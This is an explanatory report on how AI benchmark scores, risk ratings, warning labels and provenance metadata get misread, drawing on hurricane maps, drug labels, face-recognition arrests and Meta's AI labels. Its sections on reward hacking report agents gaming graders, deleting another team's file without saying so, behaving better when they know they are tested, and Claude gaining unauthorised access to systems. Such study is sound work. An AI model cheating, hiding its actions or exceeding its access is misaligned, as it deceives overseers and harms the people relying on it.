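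The number of problems and runs determines how much of a score could be luck. With 500 problems, the margin of error on a score of 80% is about 3.5 points either way, so a rival with 82% may be no better. Some tests are far smaller, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of whether models could break into a simulated company network. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one of every 20 such 12-attempt tests.

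In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the older model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 11 attempts before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. A database that stored this as "11 out of 12" would count the fault as a failure by the model. The abstract also states that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe performance in public deployment. Readers are much more likely to see that limit in the abstract than in an appendix.

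The fourth fact is whether the model could have seen the answers, either in training or during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found examples of "solution contamination", where an agent gets hold of the answer, and "grader gaming", where it exploits a weakness in the scoring.

Finally, a score needs a date, because both the model behind a product's name and what people know about the test can change.

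### When a score should expire

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Exposure to the answers raises a score and faulty tests lower it, so nobody can correct an old score of 80% by adding or subtracting a few points. The faults can also interact. Suppose 10% of the problems have tests that accept only the original programmer's way of fixing the bug. A model that solves every problem correctly but in its own way can't score above 90%. If another model scores 97%, the extra seven points may come from memory of the original fixes, in which case the higher-scoring model is worse at fixing bugs.

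A fixed expiry date would handle this badly, since a test can last for years or leak in a week. It would be better to specify the events that end a score's validity, for example:

- the problems or their solutions turn up in training data
- an audit finds that more than a stated share of the tests reject correct work
- the best models score so highly that the test no longer separates them

In August 2026, Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Once every new model passes a test, the test can't measure how far a model's abilities exceed what it requires.

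### A cheating rate belongs to its scenarios

On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete a task. The tracker defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, at 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

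In one scenario described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. An average rate of such behavior over 25 scenarios doesn't show how it is distributed among them. A model could score 4% by cheating in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or by cheating once in every 25 runs of each. In the first case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would see cheating far more often than 4% of the time.

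Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's scenarios, but on the benchmark in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Both results could be right, because the benchmarks use different tasks.

The same post describes adding a sentence to one task's prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author picked the prompt change that looked most telling and calls the work very tentative, so a 27-point drop is probably not typical. Still, if a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested, a low cheating rate on any recognisable test is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

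Cheating is also difficult to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. AISI uses an automated monitor and presents its cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. AISI also defines cheating as leaving the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule, so putting its rates in the same column as Gray Swan's would be a mistake.

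The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) is an inference that goes beyond the 25 scenarios. It has some support from Anthropic research, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat in training later behaved badly in more serious ways. The reverse inference, that a model with a cheating rate of 0.8% is safe when the stakes are high, is much weaker. The tracker does establish that some models cheat far more than others on the same tasks. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios alone, and a buyer could reasonably use it to rule out the worst models.

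### "Low risk" for different reasons

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that rating for METR. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

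A reader who remembers only that METR agreed with "low" will miss why this matters for the next model. A model could cause a catastrophe only if it were misaligned, were capable of causing the harm, and got past whatever might stop it. The table uses invented numbers for two models with the same overall risk.

| Model | Chance it is misaligned | Chance it is capable, if misaligned | Chance nothing stops it | Overall risk |
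|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.2% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A's successor | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1 in 50 |
| B's successor | 0.1% | 40% | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |

Both original models deserve the same label. But with a more capable successor, the risk doubles for B and rises two-hundredfold for A, whose label depended on its low capability. By METR's reasoning, Anthropic's models are closer to A. The real risk may be higher than the table shows, because the table changes only capability, and a more capable model may also be better at evading its monitors. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

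Developers don't always know how capable a model is, either. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities from them. Using other evidence, such as earlier trends, it still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement is reasonable for Mythos 5, but it may not hold for a successor that is only somewhat more capable.

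Anthropic's 2025 report is better in one respect because it specifies a "scope of applicability" for its conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was low for Claude Opus 4 and for other models within that scope, including Opus 4.1. A stated scope works like an expiry condition because a model outside it needs a new assessment.

Other grounds for a "low" rating also have limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on weeks of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without major incidents. That is evidence only about the ways people had used the model so far, and only if someone would have noticed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a search can miss one. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had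 missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The second result is much more reassuring than the first, but a field that read "no further incidents found" would be the same for both.

### What an outside reviewer's agreement means

"Independently reviewed" can become a label too. After reviewing another part of Anthropic's reporting, on the risk from automated research, METR agreed in May 2026 that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6. But it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests (METR, 2026). It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative one, which is another example of the missing-signal mistake.

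The terms of a review also affect how much weight it deserves. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. By contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a later assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers can't check most of the judgement behind them.

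METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but a one-word rating can't convey both.

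Thresholds can also hide near misses. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was probably accurate, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement would also have been accurate if the estimate were 1.1, and a reader planning for the next model would want to know how close it was to 2.

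### What machine-readable formats require

Software can compare models only if developers record results in a standard form. On Hugging Face, a model card can begin with a block of structured fields. The site's long-standing format for test results requires the type of task, the dataset, the metric and the value. The dataset's revision is optional, and no required field covers the prompt, the tools, the number of runs or whether the model may have seen the answers. A program can therefore read a score of "80%" from a valid record that omits most of what a person would need to interpret that score.

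*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sets out what developers should release with an open model, using "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations. It recommends that a model card cover intended uses, evaluation, risks and mitigations, among other things, but requires only that the card carry an open licence. A card that states no limits could therefore meet the framework's requirements for model cards.

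If every qualifier were compulsory, developers might fill the fields with boilerplate or stop publishing results. A reasonable minimum for a test result would be the test's version, the setup, the number of runs, the date and whether the model had been exposed to the answers, with "not checked" as an allowed value. For a risk rating, the record could name the models covered, the main reason for the rating and the events that would end it. A separate problem is how software should treat a record that lacks these fields.

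### The case for short ratings

People read short ratings. News outlets reported Gray Swan's percentages within days, and few of their readers would have opened 20 system cards. A common scale also lets buyers compare models, as nutrition labels let shoppers compare cereals, and gives developers a reason to improve. Without a shared test, readers may have nothing to compare, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each choose what to put in their own documents.

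Standardised claims are also easier to check. A short statement with a number and a date can be easier to prove wrong than a vague 186-page argument. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify.

The same essay makes a good argument against relying on ratings. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to game them. As a rating gets more attention, developers have a stronger incentive to raise it without improving the model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This helps, but developers can still train on similar tasks.

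Short summaries also leave out the reason for a rating, which readers need most when a new model comes out. It seems possible to include the reason without going back to 186 pages. Instead of "low", the summary of the August report could have read: "Low for models in use in July 2026, mainly because they lack the ability to cause a catastrophe. Reassess before using a more capable model." This is still short enough for a headline writer to read, and it would be hard to mistake for a promise about the next model.

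## Icons, wording and disclaimers: what makes people notice a limit

A clearly stated limit helps only if people notice it, and even then they may not act on it. Experiments on labels and warnings measure three outcomes: comprehension (what people think a signal means), trust (how much they believe the content or its source) and behaviour (what they buy, share, approve or investigate). Success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. For instance, a disclaimer that makes people doubt right and wrong answers equally reduces trust without helping them spot errors.

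### The browser padlock

From the 1990s, web browsers displayed a padlock when the connection to a site was encrypted, so that nobody in between could read or alter the data. The icon did not show whether the site's owner was honest. A fraudster can encrypt the connection to a fake bank site, and Google's browser team pointed out in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023) that nearly all phishing sites use encryption.

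Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the US for *It builds trust with the customers*. Each saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock in the address bar, a "tune" icon like those used for settings, or no icon. At the end, everyone saw the padlock and ticked what they thought it meant. 70% ticked the correct answer, that the connection is secure, but 74% ticked "the website is secure" and 51% ticked that it was safe to enter data. Only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing else.

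| Icon in the address bar | Would probably continue with the order | The same, among people who mentioned the padlock or its absence | Those people, after reading the browser's security panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 94% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 21% | 78% |
| None | 50% | 17% | 78% |

After the padlock was removed, people who had learned to look for it took its absence as a warning, although the shop was the same. The researchers describe the panel as reassuring, and part of the jump to 78% is a fair correction, because these people had suspected an insecure connection. But a secure connection doesn't show that a shop will deliver the goods, and some of them probably repeated the original mistake of assuming it does, despite the extra detail.

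Google scheduled the switch to the tune icon for September 2023 and kept its warning for unencrypted connections. This was possible because encryption had become normal. According to the Chromium Blog, 14% of the top million sites supported it in 2013, and by 2023 more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used it. When almost everything passes a check, it is simpler to mark only the failures. Content Credentials are far from that common, and a warning on every photo without them would mostly flag genuine photos.

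It is less clear how much the new icon helped. In the survey, fewer people clicked on the tune icon than on the padlock (40% compared with 50%), but in Google's live experiment people opened the site controls more often with the tune icon. The live result is better evidence because the survey had told people to look for security information. However, it measures how easily people find a menu, and Google's announcement has no figures on whether fewer people gave their passwords to phishing sites.

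### The hurricane forecast cone

The cone on US hurricane maps shows where the centre of a storm will probably go. NOAA's *Cone of Uncertainty* explains that forecasters mark the predicted position of the centre at 12, 24, 36 hours and so on, and draw a circle around each position. Each circle is big enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors from a five-year sample. The cone is the area the circles sweep out, and it widens because later positions are harder to predict.

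So if forecasts are about as good as in the past, the storm's centre will be outside the circle roughly one time in three at any given hour. Wind and flooding can also extend far beyond the centre. PreventionWeb recounts that Hurricane Ian's storm surge caused major flooding well to the right of the cone in 2022, and cites a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians in which nearly half assumed the cone showed every track the storm could take.

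Some people mistake the widening cone on a hurricane forecast map for a growing storm. The *Final Literature Review Summary Report*, a review of research on the cone, describes this mistake and also finds that some people outside the cone wrongly feel safe, while some inside it wrongly feel certain of being hit. In one of the studies it reviews, some interviewees called the cone the "cone of death".

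The two-thirds figure was in the map's documentation but not on the map, according to an MIT Technology Review report based on the work of data visualisation researcher Alberto Cairo. Printing it on the map might correct the belief that the cone includes every track. It probably wouldn't help people who think the cone shows the storm growing very much, because a wider shape on a map normally means a bigger thing.

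One alternative to a cone is to draw possible storm tracks as separate lines. In experiments where people judged the threat to an oil rig, those who saw lines were less likely to think the storm was growing than those who saw a cone. But they gave too much weight to any single line that crossed the rig, even though it was only one of many possibilities. In *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues tested animated tracks by asking people whether to evacuate towns at different distances from the predicted path. They also found that the tracks and the cone led to different decisions. A town deciding whether to evacuate may need a different picture from a forecaster explaining the overall uncertainty.

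### Drug facts and food labels

The drug facts box, a one-page table showing how often each good or bad outcome happens with and without a drug, is among the most successful designs. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested it in two randomised trials in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms*. Some people received real advertisements with their usual small print, and others received the same advertisements with the box instead.

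In a trial with 231 people, some saw a box that set out the numbers for two heartburn drugs side by side. Of those, 70% recognised that one drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% of those without the box. When asked which drug they would take, 68% chose the better one, compared with 31%, though the choice was hypothetical. In a second trial, 72% of people with a box correctly stated the benefit of a statin, compared with 9% of those without one. These effects are much larger than those of most AI labels. The box gave people the numbers they needed for a particular choice, whereas people who see an "AI-generated" notice have to work out its relevance themselves.

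Real purchases are harder to change than choices in a laboratory. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2021) tested four front-of-pack nutrition labels in 60 French supermarkets, in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*. Nutri-Score, the A-to-E grade that also inspired the "Image Trust Score" for news photos, performed best. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14%, but improved the overall nutritional quality of the labelled foods people bought by only 2.5%. On average, the four labels' effects were 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. That ratio may not hold for AI labels, but a label that does well in an online experiment will probably have a smaller effect in use.

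A true and favourable label can also improve people's opinion of qualities it doesn't describe. With food, this is called the health halo. "Organic" describes how ingredients are grown, but Schuldt and Schwarz (2010), in *The "organic" path to obesity?*, found that people judged organic cookies to be lower in calories than ordinary ones, even when the nutrition label gave the same calorie count for both.

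Provenance panels may have the same problem, because they led people to rate news images as more fair and unbiased, as well as clearer about their origin. One possible remedy is to name the quality people are likely to infer, for example "Source confirmed. Nobody has checked the caption." The cookie example is a reason to test that wording before relying on it.

### Disclaimers on AI answers

There is little evidence on general disclaimers for AI. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and the rest had one in small text at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. People rated the disclaimer's influence on their opinion from 1 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect.

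The lowest figure, 3.12, came from passages that had no disclaimer. People reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there, so the question can't have measured influence very well, and the study isn't good evidence that disclaimers fail. Its most useful finding is a comment from one participant, who said that the disclaimer increased their confidence in the AI because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. If many people react that way, readers could take "may be inaccurate" as a sign that the system is honest and trust it more.

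A better test measures whether people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) did this with logic questions and numerical estimates. It compared plain AI advice with three alternatives: a disclaimer about the model's limitations, highlighting of uncertain text, and an explanation that implied the answer without stating it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but generally didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the AI. A fixed disclaimer may also lose its effect over time, according to the paper.

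Explaining the AI's reasoning isn't a dependable substitute. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which explanations made people accept more recommendations, including wrong ones. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This suggests that when screen space is limited, a link to the exact paragraph that supports an answer may be more useful than three paragraphs of reasoning.

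### Face matches as "leads only"

Police departments often have clear written disclaimers about face recognition. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 23 departments whose records were detailed enough to show what officers did after a match. Fifteen of them had arrested people without independent evidence connecting those people to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

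This shows that the failing wasn't limited to one careless detective. It doesn't mean that officers ignored the policy in two-thirds of cases, because a department counted if it had made any such arrests, and few departments keep good records.

In St. Louis, the police policy on facial recognition described results as "nonscientific" and directed officers not to use them as the sole basis for any decision. The software's manual required high-quality images. A detective nevertheless uploaded a blurry picture of a man in a hood and a surgical mask, and the software returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin's. Officers then showed Gatlin's photo to the victim, whose brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. The victim first pointed to another man, but a detective steered him towards Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle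 monitor while on release. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Police can also leave the limit out of their paperwork. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified", so a judge reading it couldn't have known that software had suggested him. ID Tech reported that the judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's Kentucky case saw "good reason" to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he reached his conclusion. The Post had already found that the same police department, in Florence, had made four arrests without independent corroboration. The local prosecutor told the paper that officers must be allowed to use common sense.

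Numbers can make a lead look stronger than it is. Dillon, the Florida man whose alibi police rejected, had come up as a "93 percent match", according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025). Such a figure measures how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person, and several people in a large database could score that highly. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in Dillon's lawsuit, alleges that the investigating officer treated a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification and left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application.

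Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. Better face recognition software wouldn't have helped him, because the match was correct. He had been at the bank that day to cash a legitimate $1,500 cheque, and the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. The time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake, but according to Vernau's lawyer the police never checked it.

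### The cost of warning about everything

People respond less to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. *On the Feasibility of Fine-Grained TLS Security Configurations in Web Browsers* (2018) summarises studies in which people tended to ignore passive browser icons, while warnings that interrupted them and demanded a response worked better. But interrupting people in harmless situations leads them to underestimate real danger, so designers who overuse strong warnings can make them less effective.

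A disclaimer on every answer also doesn't help readers choose which answers to check. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. If every answer carries a warning, 5% of the warnings are on wrong answers, and a reader who spends two minutes checking each one needs about 33 hours. If the assistant instead puts warnings only on the 100 answers it rates least likely to be correct, and these include 30 of the wrong ones, 30% of the warnings are on wrong answers and checking them takes 3 hours and 20 minutes.

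The other 20 wrong answers now have no warning, so people may trust them more. Only 2.2% of unmarked answers are wrong, so some extra trust is reasonable. That risk is fine for restaurant recommendations, but for drug doses the software should require a check on every answer, whatever its score.

### Changing the task

If people don't act on a warning, a designer can change the order of the work or what the software allows them to do next. For example, people can record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* describes this as more reliable than explanations at reducing automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily), at least in one-off decisions. But three interventions of this general kind failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

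Judging first may also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful. They didn't take longer. A study this small can't rule out a modest increase in time, but it does show that the extra step needn't double the work.

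There is more evidence that making people question AI suggestions lowers their satisfaction. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance. The most effective versions were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. An employer who chooses hiring software by asking recruiters which version they like could easily end up with the one that protects applicants least.

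Software can also withhold weak results, as Turnitin does by showing an asterisk for low scores. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how withholding some advice affects people's response to the advice they still get. In the experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions, each time choosing an answer before seeing the AI's message. One group always got advice, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

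| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skill highly (115 people) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The fall in the second row wasn't statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' responses was. Since the second group was about three times as large, the changes roughly cancel out overall. A company that looked only at the average would conclude that withholding advice had no effect.

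Wolczynski and colleagues think that withholding advice spared confident people the effort of weighing it against their own opinion. Another possible explanation is irritation. When the AI withheld advice from one group, it recommended another good option to the other group, even to people who had already chosen well. Those who were confident in their choice might have found this annoying and paid less attention afterwards.

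The result is also worrying because confident participants accepted more of the AI's advice even though its silences contained no information about quality. The instructions said the AI gave advice when its input was judged to be beneficial, but the software chose at random when to stay silent. A company could likewise get people to accept more of its product's results by falsely claiming to filter out weak ones. If a product withholds results, its makers should publish the rule for withholding them and the error rate among the results that remain.

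The most direct remedy for the police cases is to require a second kind of evidence before anyone acts. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit agreed in a settlement that officers must collect independent evidence about a suspect identified by AI before seeking an arrest warrant. This is stronger than calling a match a lead, because it specifies what officers must do before they go further. It takes more of investigators' time and may delay some justified arrests. But federal investigators of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol used face recognition along with phone location data and social media posts, so the requirement is compatible with using the software on hard cases.

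The second piece of evidence has to be independent, and a photo lineup often isn't. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a lineup 60% of the time and any particular innocent person 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. But if software put an innocent man in the lineup because he looks like the person in the footage, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2. The lineup then mostly confirms the resemblance the software already found. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups tainted this way. A bank's timestamp or a phone's location is a much better check because it doesn't depend on anyone's appearance.

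### Testing what a signal does not mean

Comprehension tests usually ask people what a signal means. On a test like that, 70% of people would have passed for the padlock, because they ticked that the connection was secure. Only 11% ticked that and nothing false. A test for overinterpretation therefore needs to include false statements that a sensible person might believe.

Here is what such a test could include for a face-recognition result that reads "Possible match, similarity 93%":

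| Statement | Does it follow from the result? | Mistake it detects |
|---|---|---|
| The software found this person's photo similar to the image | Yes | Distrusting everything |
| There is a 93% chance that this is the same person | No | Taking similarity for probability |
| The person in the image must be somewhere in the database | No | Assuming that a search always has a right answer |
| The software checked where this person was at the time | No | Assuming a check that nobody made |
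| A different person could also get a high score | Yes | Taking a match for proof |

A developer could run the test in five steps:

1. Recruit the people who will use the signal. Detectives may read a match differently from online volunteers.
2. Show it as it will appear in the product, and ask an open question first, such as "What does this tell you?" A list of statements can suggest mistakes that people wouldn't have made by themselves.
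3. Ask whether each statement follows, doesn't follow, or the person can't tell. Give some people the same statements without the signal, to find out what they believed anyway.
4. Report the acceptance of true statements and the rejection of false ones separately. Someone who agrees with everything will get full marks on the first and zero on the second.
5. Give people a decision. Detectives could receive a case file with a match and an unchecked alibi, and choose what to do next.

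The test should also cover the blank, failed and uncertain versions of the signal. Small samples are enough to find confusing words, but comparing two designs takes more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 11% to 20%, a developer needs about 250 people per version.

The answer key also needs checking, because a misreading can be marked correct if the key is wrong, as happened with the "Image Trust Score". Someone other than the label's designer should write the key and base it on what the software measures.

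Finally, the developer should repeat the decision after people have used the product for a few weeks, because a detective who reads "possible match" carefully in a test may read it differently after fifty searches.

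## Passing a signal and its limits from one program to another

A developer can test how detectives or teachers read a signal in the program that produces it, but many signals reach people through other programs, which copy some fields, rename others and drop the rest. A stated limit that readers understand on a detector's results page doesn't help a disciplinary panel that sees only "AI flag: yes" in a student's file.

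### How limits get lost

Metadata is usually lost for ordinary reasons. When a website shrinks a photo to save space, its software often builds a new file from the pixels and leaves out the metadata. Some sites delete metadata on purpose because it can reveal where someone lives. Metadata can also disappear when people copy or reformat a file, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

Error rates are lost when a database has no column for them. Suppose a university uses one AI detector for essays and another for lab reports. Each checks 10,000 pieces of work, 10% of them written by AI, and catches 80% of the AI-written work. The first wrongly flags 0.1% of human work and the second 4%. About 99% of the first detector's flags are right, compared with 69% of the second's. If the database stores both as "AI flag: yes", people using it later can work out only that 81% of all flags were right.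 That figure is too low for a student flagged by the first detector and too high for one flagged by the second.

Readers can also mistake a copied result for new evidence. Suppose a flag is copied from an essay into a student's file, and from there into a reference for a work placement. Someone who finds both entries may count them as two findings. If AI wrote 1% of essays and a flag is 20 times as likely on an AI-written essay as on a human one, a single flag raises the chance of AI writing to about 17%. A second, independent flag would raise it to about 80%, but a copy of the first leaves it at 17%.

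Corrections can also fail to pass from one program to another. If a developer withdraws a faulty version of its detector in May, the copies that other programs made in April stay unchanged.

### Meta's "Made with AI" label

A program can keep a file's metadata but lose what the metadata means. In May 2024, Meta began labeling synthetic content across its platforms "Made with AI", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, a summary of Meta's own account. Meta identified this content partly from standard indicators that editing programs write into files.

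Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with cameras. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* describes tests in which using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" triggered the label. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, saw it on a picture of a basketball game he had shot on film 40 years earlier. He guessed that using Adobe's cropping tool and flattening the image might have caused it, according to a report from The Verge reposted by APH Networks.

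For the speck, the process went roughly like this:

1. A photographer removes a speck of dust with a generative tool.
2. The editing program records in the metadata that the photographer used such a tool, which is true.
3. Instagram's software finds the indicator and adds its only AI badge.
4. A viewer reads "Made with AI" and concludes that the whole picture is synthetic.

The error occurred at the third step. The standard vocabulary for photo metadata has separate codes for media created by a generative model and media edited with one. A single badge can't express that difference, so a more accurate detector wouldn't have helped.

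In July 2024 Meta changed the label to "AI info", which people could click for details. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) quotes a company statement admitting that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations". The Decoder's *Meta responds to criticism, changes 'Made with AI' label to 'AI info'* notes that Meta kept using the same metadata standards.

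The new label is no longer false when applied to a retouched photo, but only because it is so vague. The same two words appear on a wedding picture with one speck removed and on a picture of a wedding that never took place, and viewers have to click to find out which they are seeing. In the experiment on image trust labels, hardly anyone clicked for an explanation. A label such as "Photo edited with AI: small area replaced" would be more useful, provided the editing program had recorded the size of the edit.

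According to Meta, adverts made with its own AI tools now carry an "AI info" label if the tools created or materially edited the image, but not if they only resized it or corrected its colour. The label is usually in a menu, but it appears beside "Sponsored" if the image contains a photorealistic AI-generated person. Because Meta is introducing the tools gradually, some adverts made with them have no label.

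### What EU law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for part of this chain. Companies that provide generative AI systems must add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems produce, and make that output detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the EU market by then had until 2 December to comply. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

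Organisations that use the systems have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly. They must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility.

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set out how to comply. The code is voluntary. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed it, according to the European Commission, and those that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate. The main technical commitments are:

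- Images, audio, video and documents normally get two marks. One is signed metadata recording whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and the other is an invisible watermark.
- Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it gets only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens is exempt.
- Providers must offer a detection tool, usually free, and its results must name the technique behind them as far as is technically feasible.
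- Anyone who uses the tool can ask for a signed copy of the result. It must include a hash of the content, an identifier for the tool and a timestamp.

IPTC, which maintains a widely used standard for photo metadata, says that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed metadata.

The signed result is the best part of the code for preventing overinterpretation. When one newsroom sends it to another, the second can confirm which file the first checked, with which tool and when. But the result doesn't have to include an error rate, even though providers must measure how often their detection goes wrong, both on their own content and on other content.

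Each tool only has to detect its own provider's marks, so for now someone checking a picture may have to try several tools. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their tools work together, for example through a shared service or a public "signpost" in the file that indicates which detector to use.

The biggest gap is at the platforms. According to the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, a platform that only passes on other people's content has no duty under the article, though it is "strongly encouraged" to preserve the marks. The code also only encourages this. Article 50 therefore allows a social network to delete metadata that the provider of an image generator can be fined for leaving out. The watermark is included partly so that a mark remains after the metadata is deleted.

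These rules would only partly have prevented Meta's mistake. The code encourages providers to record the type of edit, such as removing an object, but it also recommends combining several edits into one metadata marker to limit complexity. Little information is lost if that marker lists every edit, but if it has room only for the broadest description, removing a speck could again be recorded as "AI-manipulated". The visible label for deepfakes must show the letters "AI", while adding "generated" or "modified" is optional.

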